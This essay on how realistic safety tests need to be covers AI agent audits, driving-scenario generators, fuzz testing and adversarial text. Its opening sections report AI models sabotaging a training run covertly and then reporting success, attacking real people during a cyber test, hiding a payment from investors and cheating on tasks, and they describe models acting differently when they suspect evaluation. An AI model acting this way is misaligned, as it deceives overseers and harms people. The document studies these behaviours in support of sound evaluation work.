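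An experiment at OpenAI comes closer to showing a cause. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from production. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in production, and the gap was largest for those that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming an objective shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives.

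This experiment both supports and complicates the case for realism filters. Contrived tests can evidently make a model look worse than it is. But a filter such as Petri's checks for signs that a scenario is a test, and here, knowing it was being tested had little effect on the model by itself. Developers might gain more by checking whether the target could misunderstand what it is supposed to do in the scenario.

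### Audits planned in advance

The auditor causes some false alarms. Souly and colleagues had told their auditor to try to find misalignment, and it sometimes altered harmless tasks to provoke a reaction. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and some targets then refused to help. The team removed that instruction for the ordinary research tasks.

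A more thorough remedy is to write the scenario in detail beforehand. One group of researchers had language models draft "blueprints" that specified the files, the system prompt, the tools and the auditor's role. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16 scenarios that gave it a chance to sabotage code. They ran each scenario five times from a blueprint and five times from a short seed, for 160 audits in all. Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge.

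Neither group of audits showed clear sabotage. The blueprint audits produced fewer suspicious transcripts, but those that still looked suspicious on closer reading were more worrying. Flagged transcripts from the short seeds often turned out to show the auditor nudging Gemini towards sabotage, while those from the blueprints more often showed a choice Gemini had made by itself. Sabotage did not explain these choices well, but many of them were arguably unauthorised. Other cases looked like sabotage only at first. In one audit, Gemini left out a test score that would have triggered a warning about dangerous capabilities, but it had permission to exclude outliers and had disclosed the omission.

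Gemini wrote that it suspected a test in three of the 80 short-seed audits and in none of the blueprint audits, a difference too small to mean much. The main benefit of the blueprints was consistency. The short seeds produced a different invented workplace each time, while the blueprints gave five comparable runs of the same situation. Five runs are still few enough to miss rare behaviour. If Gemini would sabotage the code in 5 per cent of runs of one scenario, five runs would have only a 23 per cent chance of showing it.

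Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a similar result from *Gram*, an auditing tool for Gemini agents, where more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges cut measured sabotage to near zero. Fewer nudges alone could lower the figure, which weakens the result as evidence about realism.

### Failures that need some drama

A developer who removed every contrived element might end up with tests in which nothing notable happens. Google DeepMind researchers have found it very hard to get a model to do anything surprising or concerning without drama or some other unnatural element. Their best realistic examples started from strange behaviour that people had reported from actual use, and most of those had harmless explanations, such as ambiguous instructions.

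Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by contrast, searched for scenarios that made models fail. In one, the model being tested plays the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to train another model in a way that the agent believes will remove that model's ability to say it withdraws consent. The agent has objected twice. The project lead has restricted its posting rights, and the training run is due to start that night with the safety checks turned off.

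In the transcript the study describes most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would restart a cancelled run. It zeroed out the file that controlled the intervention, so that the training appeared to work but changed nothing, and reported success. It disclosed this only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file.

Over 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and hid it in 11. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, though, including Sonnet 4.6 in 11 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. These results aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers had tuned the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could also still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

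The blueprint audits had found no clear sabotage in 160 attempts with a preview version of the same Gemini model. The difference probably comes mostly from the scenario, which included overruled objections, a silenced agent and a deadline. A realism judge might well have rejected some of these details, since these judges tend to find high stakes unrealistic. But an agent could disagree with its instructions and have the access to undermine them, and a developer would want to know what Gemini does in that situation.

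The runs give little sign that Gemini sabotaged the training because it thought the scenario was a game. It voiced a suspicion of being tested in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. If suspicion had made no difference, we would expect 6.6 covert cases among the 12, and 7 is the closest whole number. Lynch and colleagues point out that such small groups are weak evidence either way, and that the model may have suspected a test without saying so.

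Some failures occur in undramatic scenarios. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company. The papers showed a $35,000 payment to the founder. At his request, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the line that recorded it. It refused only when he asked for false board minutes. The subtler requests in Ahlqvist and colleagues' realistic audits had generally not swayed GPT-5.5, so a model can do well on average over many seeds and still fail seriously in one ordinary-looking situation.

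Developers can avoid invented scenarios by replaying real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recent, anonymised conversations and having the new model respond in place of the old one. This makes the context as realistic as possible, but a replay can't include situations that haven't happened yet.

### A simulation with real people in it

In July 2026, a security test at the UK AI Security Institute showed the risk of dismissing a failure because the model thought nothing was real. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

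Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

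These findings weaken the puzzle argument considerably. A model's stated belief that a scenario is simulated may be more an excuse for its action than the cause, and the belief can be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer can follow this advice and still filter by keeping the failures from contrived scenarios and labelling them with what the model believed at the time.

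### Which way the bias runs

For recent Claude models, the evidence mostly suggests that unrealistic audits understate misbehaviour. Critique refinement raised the concerning scores of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although reward hacking by Sonnet 4.5 did not noticeably change. Experiments on test awareness found a bias in the same direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when their awareness of being tested was removed and less when it was added.

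For GPT-5.5, by contrast, ordinary audits found more misbehaviour than realistic ones. Some of that misbehaviour was compliance with blunt requests, which real users can also make, so the higher figure is not simply an exaggeration. Contrived scenarios probably overstate Gemini's misbehaviour when it takes them for puzzles, but Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse in the realistic audits.

These conclusions may not last, because newer models recognise tests far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Souly and colleagues found remarks about possible testing in 17.1 per cent of their scenarios with a pre-release Opus 4.5 that was allowed to reason, though they used different tests. At 96 per cent, researchers can hardly compare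 suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones, because they would expect fewer than one unsuspicious run in every 20.

Recognising a test also seems to affect more of what the models do. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But the company gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic and the UK institute also disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

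The effect can change from one version of a model to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. Its successor, Fable 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent without the line and 7 per cent with it.

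## Limits on physics, likelihood and blame in driving tests

Developers testing driving software can write some limits as numbers, such as how hard a car can brake, whereas how real a chatbot audit looks is partly a matter of opinion. For these limits, they don't have to rely on language models, whose assessments of traffic scenes vary with the road and the weather.

Generated driving tests need some limits, because a search program rewarded only for crashes will find useless ones. It may produce last-moment swerves that nobody could avoid, or motion that no real car is capable of. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most methods for generating critical tests fail the tested vehicle unfairly because they ignore what it can do, including how hard it can brake.

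A generator can limit the other car to motion that physics allows, which makes the scenario feasible. It can limit the car to what human drivers usually do, which makes the scenario likely. It can also require that a competent driver could have avoided the crash, which makes the test valid because a right response exists. A crash can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a car that pulls out of a driveway a few metres ahead moves in a possible and fairly common way, but even a competent driver may be unable to stop in time.

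### The 20 likeliest moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a limit on likelihood with a limit on unavoidable crashes. Its generator starts from a recorded traffic scene and takes control of one car near the car under test. Every half second, it chooses that car's next move from 3,969 combinations of 63 acceleration levels and 63 turning rates. A traffic model trained on real drives estimates how probable each move is, and the generator may use only the 20 most likely.

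The second limit is a safety function, V. For a traffic situation s,

V(s) = min over π of [max over t of h(sₜ)],

where π is a way of driving the tested car and t is a moment in the future. The value of h is −1 while the two cars keep a minimum distance and 16 when they don't. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving avoids the crash. If it is positive, none does. Cui and colleagues can't calculate V exactly, so they train a neural network to estimate it from 300,000 simulated interactions.

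The search picks whichever of the 20 permitted moves brings the cars closest together while keeping V at or below zero. A move that makes V positive gets a large penalty, so the search picks one only if all 20 moves make V positive.

Cui and colleagues tested the generator on 1,000 scenes. They measured the crash rate while the tested car repeated its recorded path, unable to react, and the solution rate while a planning program drove the car and tried to avoid the crash.

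| Moves the search may use | Safety function | Crash rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 likeliest | yes | 20.3% | 90.1% |
| 20 likeliest | yes | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| 20 likeliest | no | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| 50 likeliest | yes | 79.4% | 81.7% |
| 100 likeliest | yes | 80.5% | 80.1% |

Removing the safety function raises the crash rate by less than 7 percentage points but lowers the solution rate by almost 34. Cui and colleagues conclude that the search then produces crashes that nobody could avoid. That is probably true of many of them, but the solution rate alone can't prove it, because the planner may also crash by making the kind of mistake that tests are meant to find. A high solution rate doesn't show that the scenarios are useful either, since a generator that produced only easy ones would score 100 per cent.

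Tightening the likelihood limit from 20 moves to 10 eliminates almost three quarters of the crashes. Loosening it from 20 to 100 adds few crashes and makes the driving less natural, with a measure of how far the car's speeds differ from recorded ones rising from 0.161 to 0.517. Twenty therefore looks like a sensible compromise for producing many natural-looking crashes. But Cui and colleagues never remove the limit entirely, since even 100 moves are only 2.5 per cent of the list.

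At each step, the 3,949 moves ranked below the top 20 have no chance of being accepted, so no later weighting can recover the failures they would have caused. A driver who faints or whose tyre bursts may well make a move that a model of ordinary traffic ranks that low.

The rule also admits the 20 most likely moves regardless of how probable they are. On an empty straight road, those moves might cover 99.9 per cent of the probability the model assigns. At a junction with 200 equally likely moves, they would cover only 10 per cent, and the rule would exclude the other 180 moves even though each is as likely as those it admits. A developer could avoid this by admitting moves, starting with the most likely, until they cover a fixed share of the probability, such as 99 per cent.

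The list of moves only includes accelerations from −5 to 5 m/s², although cars can brake harder than that in an emergency. The generator therefore can't test what happens when the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², even if the traffic model assigns that a high probability.

Models trained mostly on safe driving may also be poor at showing crashes. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), people watched videos generated by such models and checked whether the expected collisions happened. One label for a missing collision, "agent vanishes", covers videos in which the other road user disappears or fades from the scene.

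### The careful and competent driver

Developers can judge whether a crash was avoidable by comparing the system with a model of a good human driver. This comparison has a legal basis in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed on motorway-type roads for long periods without further commands from the driver, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

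The regulation sets specific conditions for some dangers. Its rule on cars that cut in includes the condition that their sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For situations without a specific rule, the text on the legal database Lexploria requires the system to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the regulation's two computer models of this driver: a Japanese model based on reaction time and the fuzzy safety model.

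Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use these models to decide which crashes count against a system. Their generator, CARS, selects a nearby car that could become a threat and steers it into a conflict with the tested car. After a crash, they replay the other car's exact motion with a reference driver in place of the system. The reference driver follows the same path but does its own braking. The crash counts if

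C(system) = 1 and C(reference) = 0,

where C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Xiao and colleagues use the fuzzy safety model as their main reference. It brakes gently when the gap would be too short if the other car braked hard, and more firmly as a crash becomes imminent. It has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². They check its results against the Japanese model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances. The generator produced 408 crashes in city traffic.

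| Who must be able to avoid the crash | Crashes that count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 362 | 88.7% |
| Japanese model | 325 | 79.7% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 396 | 97.1% |
| All three | 301 | 73.8% |
| At least one of the three | 399 | 97.8% |

Whether 98 of the crashes, almost a quarter of the total, count as avoidable depends on the choice of reference driver. If a crash is a genuine failure when at least one of the three reference drivers could have avoided it, a developer who deletes every disputed crash hides 98 of 399 genuine failures, or 25 per cent. Xiao and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements because they identify the borderline cases.

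The result also depends on the road. With the fuzzy safety model as reference, 76.4 per cent of the crashes on Chinese highways counted, but only 57.5 per cent of those at a German roundabout. Xiao and colleagues say the roundabout figure is low because the reference drivers can only brake. In a roundabout, cars often approach from the side, where steering may help more.

For the same reason, the 88.7 per cent is a lower limit. It includes only crashes that a driver could have avoided by braking, and a driver might have steered out of some of the others. That limit assumes that the other car would have moved in the same way. At the roundabout, nearly 400 crashes didn't count as avoidable, and a developer who discarded them could lose many genuine failures. Regulation 157 concerns lane keeping on motorway-type roads, so its reference driver is a questionable standard for roundabouts.

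### What counts as impossible motion

There is strong evidence that limits improve a test set. Xiao and colleagues ran three other generators through the same procedure. With the fuzzy safety model as reference, between 7.3 and 44.8 per cent of the generators' crashes counted, so a developer who used the raw totals would mostly have been counting crashes that are of little use for judging the system. One generator steers the other car by a geometric rule, and that car's peak acceleration averaged 29 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity.

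Xiao and colleagues treat motion as infeasible if it exceeds any of three limits: 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration, or 12.65 m/s³ of jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. Their generator describes the other car's possible actions with a mixture of eight bell curves, and they also built a simpler version that uses a single curve.

The simpler version produced 28 crashes that the fuzzy safety model could have avoided. Only 7 of them (25.0 per cent) remained when Xiao and colleagues barred all infeasible motion, compared with 352 of 362 (97.2 per cent) for the full version. The two versions had almost the same score for variety in crash severity before this check (0.797 and 0.798), but the simpler version's score then fell to 0.373, while the full version's hardly changed. Twenty-eight crashes is a small sample, but the difference is too large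 to be due to chance.

A limit on motion can also be too strict. Another generator, SafeSim, produced 13 crashes that counted, and none stayed within the limits at every step. When up to a tenth of the steps were allowed to exceed a limit, 8 of the 13 passed. A developer could repair a scenario with one bad step instead of deleting it.

Measurement error can make normal driving look physically impossible. The simulator gives a car's position every tenth of a second, and calculating jerk from these positions magnifies small errors about a thousandfold. Xiao and colleagues estimate that errors of about a centimetre can produce an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³, well above the limit, even when a car moves smoothly. They smooth the positions before calculating jerk, but a developer who skipped this step would reject ordinary driving.

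Not all three limits are laws of physics, either. The sideways limit comes from a proposal for a UN regulation on steering equipment, and a driver who swerves on a dry road can exceed it. Developers also disagree about how hard a car can brake. Xiao and colleagues call braking above 7 m/s² infeasible, while *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark of how driving models respond to sudden hazards, assumes the tested car can brake at 8 m/s².

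### Crashes that a machine could have avoided

A human reference may be too lenient, because a computer can react faster than a person. At 50 km/h, a car travels 10.4 metres during the fuzzy safety model's reaction time. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) includes a simpler reference driver that is based on the regulation's rule for cars that cut in and reacts in 0.35 seconds. With the same brakes, a system that reacted this quickly would stop 5.6 metres sooner. If an obstacle appeared between the two stopping points, the faster system could stop in time, but a crash would not count against it under the slower standard.

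In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a driving system crashed in 6 of 216 runs of one type of test. All six crashes were physically avoidable, because braking at 5.56 to 6.07 m/s² would have been enough and the car could brake at 7.06 m/s². The system didn't brake in any of them.

A human reference driver might not have avoided these collisions. At the start of the runs, the car was between 1.14 and 1.25 seconds from a collision. The required braking is the closing speed divided by twice the time left, which implies a closing speed of about 50 km/h. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, at most half a second would remain, and the reference driver would need to brake at 14 m/s² or more. Unless the reference driver had slowed down beforehand, it would crash in all six runs, so none of them would count against the system being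 tested, even if that system never braked.

*ReactBench-AD* uses a physical standard instead. It places an object in the car's path and counts the collision as unavoidable only if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s², starting at once, would prevent it. Unavoidable collisions occurred only at the shortest look-ahead time, half a second, where they made up 22 per cent of the samples in one data set and 28 per cent in the other. A driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react would probably hit many of the objects counted as avoidable before starting to brake.

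The objection is therefore sound, but the physical standard counts some crashes that no real system could avoid, because no system reacts in zero time. The human standard is closer to what the regulation requires, while the physical one shows where there is room for improvement. A developer can record how each crash is classified under both standards, without deleting any.

Both standards can also overlook what the system did earlier. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used two language models to generate highway scenarios, about 91 per cent of which ended in a crash. They call a crash avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

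v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed in metres per second.

When the tested car's target speed was 60 miles per hour, 39.8 per cent of the crashes were avoidable, compared with 80.3 per cent at 48 miles per hour. The lower speed reduces the required distance from 57 metres to 37, so a crash that was unavoidable in its last two seconds may have been avoidable a little earlier by slowing down. A developer who discarded the unavoidable crashes could hide that the car drives too fast.

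This comparison is only suggestive. Ghazal and colleagues generated new scenarios for each speed. With one of the two other generators they tested, the avoidable share stayed at about 31 per cent. They also describe their rule as a heuristic, with limits they chose themselves.

### Crashes modelled on real ones

Developers can also make the other car behave like the drivers in real crashes. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL, which choose the other car's path by hand-written criteria such as how close it comes to a collision.

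Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, kept about 144, and extracted the paths of 385 road users. They trained a neural network to place similar driving behaviour close together, first on ordinary drives and then on the crashes. For each test, a traffic model generates 32 paths for the other car. The method keeps the 6 that come closest to the tested car and picks the one that most resembles known unsafe driving.

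In one scene, SEAL made the other car merge straight into the tested car, while the new method produced a cut-in that narrowly missed. Overall, the new method produced more near-misses, more glancing blows and more collisions that the tested car initiated, but fewer side-on crashes. The outcome therefore depends more on how the tested car drives, which makes a failure more informative.

Stoler and colleagues also trained driving programs on the scenarios. Programs trained on the crash-based versions had success rates averaging 9.2 per cent higher in relative terms. The average rose from 36.8 to 40.4 per cent for CAT and from 39.8 to 42.8 per cent for SEAL. Most of the gain came from the programs leaving the road less often, and crash rates barely changed. This shows that the scenarios are better for training, but not that they reveal more genuine failures in a test. The programs failed more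 often in the forced scenarios, succeeding in about a third of them compared with 39 per cent of the crash-based ones. Without a reference driver, we can't tell how many of those extra failures were avoidable.

Real crashes also show that some assumptions about realism are wrong. SEAL penalised paths that left the road, but Stoler and colleagues later dropped this penalty because drivers in real crashes often leave the road. A filter that rejected off-road driving as unrealistic would remove these cases.

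But they also filtered their collection by hand, removing videos that showed unavoidable collisions, were of poor quality or had too little footage before the crash. The method therefore learns what a realistic crash looks like from crashes that people judged avoidable and that a camera recorded clearly.

### What testers in the industry think

Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people from 7 companies in Sweden in 2022 for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). The sample is too small to show what the whole industry believes, but the interviewees had practical reasons for wanting either more filtering or less.

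Several interviewees were concerned about relevance. Two who were interviewed together said that search programs can find unrealistic or extremely improbable scenarios, and they wanted the search to take probability into account. An engineer who tests perception software said that many of the scenarios were irrelevant to that software. Filtering by relevance would save this engineer more work than filtering by likelihood.

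Other interviewees worried more about missing scenarios. A product owner at a vehicle manufacturer said that companies still had too few critical scenarios rather than too many. The head of architecture at an IT company would test situations that nobody has yet seen in traffic, because roads change, and mentioned the arrival of scooters and aeroplanes that had landed on roads. Another interviewee said that falling objects such as flying wheels cause many accidents every year, and that no list could include every case.

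Records of human crashes don't settle which scenarios are worth testing either. One interviewee pointed out that a crash caused by a drunk driver may be irrelevant to a machine. People also often foresee and avoid dangers, leaving no accident report, but a machine might fail in the same situations. Stoler and colleagues' method could miss such failures because it looks for behaviour that resembles recorded human crashes.

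One engineer suggested spending less effort on finding every critical scenario and more on how the car responds to unknown ones, giving the example of a Tesla that failed to identify a horse-drawn carriage. The engineer thought it was reasonable not to test for carriages, as long as the car slows down or pulls over when it can't tell what is ahead. Developers can test that response with almost any unfamiliar object, including an implausible one.

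## Unlikely inputs that attackers and large user populations produce

Most drivers try not to crash, so in traffic it is reasonable to ask how often a dangerous move occurs. Likelihood is a poor guide for a system that takes messages from anyone, because an attacker can make a rare input common by sending it on purpose. Suppose that attackers account for a share α of all conversations. The probability of meeting an input x in use is then

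p(x) = (1 − α) u(x) + α b(x),

where u(x) is the probability that an ordinary user sends x and b(x) is the probability that an attacker does.

Suppose a strange message makes a support agent pay refunds it shouldn't. Ordinary users would write it once in a trillion conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and a tenth of the attackers use the message, it turns up about once in a million conversations. That is a million times the rate you would estimate from records of ordinary use. The value of b(x) also depends on whether x works, since attackers repeat and share inputs that make a system fail.

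### What an attacker can know, send and afford

Testers still need to limit the inputs they consider, because an attacker who could change anything could make any system fail. The attacker's knowledge, resources and ability to send inputs are a better basis for that limit than likelihood. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes an attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge and the "strategy space", which is the set of changes the attacker can make.

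A customer on a food-delivery platform knows what the app shows, can learn more about the support agent by trying things out, and can send it any text, but can't edit the courier's location records. Tests with bizarre messages therefore belong in the test set, however rarely customers write that way, while tests with edited location records belong there only if the developer also wants to guard against dishonest employees.

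Cost matters because many attacks take repeated attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 works and each costs 2 cents, a success costs $20 on average, which is too much for a $10 voucher but not for a $200 refund. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures an attacker's effort by the computing it requires, and suggests that future work make a similar comparison between the value of the outcome and the attacker's investment.

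The budget also affects the measured failure rate, because each extra attempt in an attack or extra branch in an audit is another chance to find a failure. *Fair ASR* (2026) cites several studies in which the success of attacks on language models depends strongly on the budget. It also points out that benchmarks can standardise the questions and judges but still let search settings differ between attacks. A reported success rate means little unless the developer also reports how many attempts each attack had.

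A high cost is not always a good reason to discard a test, though, because an attack that costs the first attacker $20 to find might cost everyone who copies it 2 cents. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts all the computing that goes into an attack, but acknowledges that an attack copied from the internet would register as needing none.

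### Random characters and Unix programs

Software testers had a similar argument decades ago about fuzz testing, which feeds random input to a program to see whether it fails. In UW-Madison's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, the computer scientist Barton Miller traces the method to a stormy night in 1988, when he was connected to his office computer by telephone. Rain caused noise on the line, which put stray characters into his commands, and these crashed common Unix programs.

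In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 standard programs, including text editors, compilers and a mail program. Between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed or stopped responding on each of the six versions of Unix that they tested fully. IBM's version had gone through commercial product testing, but 24.5 per cent of its programs still failed.

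Random characters are about as implausible as input can be, but these tests were valid because a program can always do something better than crash, even if it only prints an error message. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) describes this standard as almost simplistic, because a compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass. Most tests of AI systems need a more specific right answer, and an unreadable digit doesn't have one. But some rules hold for any input. A support agent should never give out another customer's address, however garbled the request, so a developer can test that rule without a plausibility filter.

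The first reviews of the work were harsh, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing*, and one suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. Much of the criticism concerned the lack of formal theory. Miller and colleagues had several answers to the partly fair objection that nobody types such input. Some of the crashes came from input that a person might carelessly type, people sometimes open the wrong kind of file in an editor, and telephone lines were noisy.

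Sverrisson (1990), a user in Iceland, reported in *Reliability of Unix utilities* that many programs failed on his ordinary Icelandic text, which others regarded as "random 8-bit junk". English letters have codes that fit into seven bits, but some Icelandic letters need eight. Miller and colleagues had found one such fault in a program that formats equations. The program read eight-bit characters as negative numbers and then looked for data outside its table.

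Some of the bugs may have existed because a programmer thought the input that triggers them was unlikely. One debugging program hung if a file ended in the middle of a line, and Miller and colleagues speculate that its author didn't expect that to happen. A plausibility filter based on the same assumption would remove the tests that expose such a bug.

Attackers had already exploited one of these faults. The Internet worm of 1988 got into computers partly through an input routine that didn't check how much text it was reading. Random characters crashed two network programs that used the same routine. A random string that overruns a program's memory usually stops the program, but an attacker can choose a string that gives them control of it. The crash is therefore useful evidence of a possible security flaw, even if no honest user would type the string that caused it.

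Developers were slow to fix the bugs. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found about 40 per cent of them still present in exactly the same form, although the team had published the faulty lines of code and the random inputs. Failure rates had fallen on all three systems the team could compare, for example from 29 to 23 per cent on Sun's. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reported that 12 per cent of the programs still failed on Linux, 16 per cent on MacOS and 19 per cent on FreeBSD. Some of the faults dated from 1994. One program hung on a file containing only a carriage return.

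Miller and colleagues argued that other software may still depend on the failing programs that sceptics had called obscure. The Unix manual, for instance, still uses a text formatter that most people stopped using directly long ago.

Fuzz testing also provides an argument for making inputs more realistic. In 1995, Miller and colleagues tested 38 programs with windows and menus. When the input included corrupted messages, 58 per cent of the programs failed, though they conceded that it might be reasonable to call such messages unlikely. When the input consisted only of legal key presses and mouse events in a random order, 26 per cent failed, which they considered the most damning result.

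Valid input can also expose faults that pure noise misses, because a program often rejects noise at its first check, before running the rest of its code. In the 1995 tests, input with more valid structure reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs. But valid input can still be unlikely. Random clicks in a window are valid, for example, though nobody keeps making them for long. A tester can use both kinds of input, so there is no need to delete the noise.

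### Altered text and its meaning

Attacks on text classifiers usually change a few words in a sentence with a known label. As with altered images, the classifier's new answer is a mistake only if the old label still fits. One review advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" flipped a classifier's verdict, which is clearly a mistake. Another attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which a classifier would arguably be right to call negative.

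Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give both examples and measure how much the success of such attacks depends on changes of meaning. They studied TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word. It allows a replacement only if the two vectors, a and b, have a high enough cosine similarity:

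cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. TextFooler requires only 0.5. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, the average answer was close to "not sure". The researchers used further surveys to set stricter minimums of 0.9 for single words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. People then agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning.

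With these limits, the attack rarely succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model of the time.

| Texts | Success of the original attack | Success with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The checks on meaning caused nearly all of this drop. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit for single words, the success rate rose to between 53 and 87 per cent, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than 2 percentage points.

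Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about reviews that nine attack programs, including TextFooler, had altered. Participants' labels differed from the original label for 28 per cent of the altered reviews. Their labels also differed for 11 per cent of unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

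The attacks differed widely. For two of them, people chose the original label only 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. A tester who counted every success of these two attacks as a mistake would badly overstate the classifier's errors, which is a strong reason to check whether an attack has changed the input's meaning.

People gave reviews altered by TextFooler their original label 85.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews. This suggests that the limits set by Morris and colleagues remove many real mistakes, because a change can alter a review's exact meaning and still leave it clearly positive or negative. In their test on sentences from film reviews, the original attack succeeded on about 87 of every 100. If 85.9 per cent of those successes were real mistakes, there were about 74, and the stricter version found at most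 11. The stricter limits would hide about 86 per cent of the real mistakes. This is a rough estimate, since the two studies attacked different classifiers and selected texts differently.

Participants thought that a computer had altered 60 per cent of the altered reviews and 21 per cent of the untouched ones. A filter based on their judgments would therefore reject about a fifth of the genuine reviews.

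Participants were less likely to identify an altered review as computer-altered when they noticed grammar errors in it (45 per cent of the time) than when they noticed none (73 per cent). Mistakes apparently made a review seem more human, so a filter that removed ungrammatical text could make a test set less realistic.

### Whether the attacker needs a human reader

Both studies support filtering for meaning when a developer wants to know whether a classifier misclassifies a text, but not when the developer wants to know whether someone can make the system fail. If an altered request gets an agent to release private data, it hardly matters whether the request still means the same as the original.

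The limits on an attacker depend partly on who reads the text. A phishing email has to fool its recipient as well as the spam filter, so awkward wording makes it less dangerous. Dyrmishi and colleagues are concerned with such cases, and make an exception for attacks on systems that don't involve or affect people. Morris and colleagues also say that some settings call for fewer limits, such as illegally shared documents, whose readers know that someone has altered them and don't mind.

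*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) is about language models that review scientific papers. It includes tests with 31 graduate students, partly to find out whether alterations inside a paper can go unnoticed. This is a sensible question if people also read the submission, but if only a model reads it, whoever altered the paper doesn't need to hide the changes from people.

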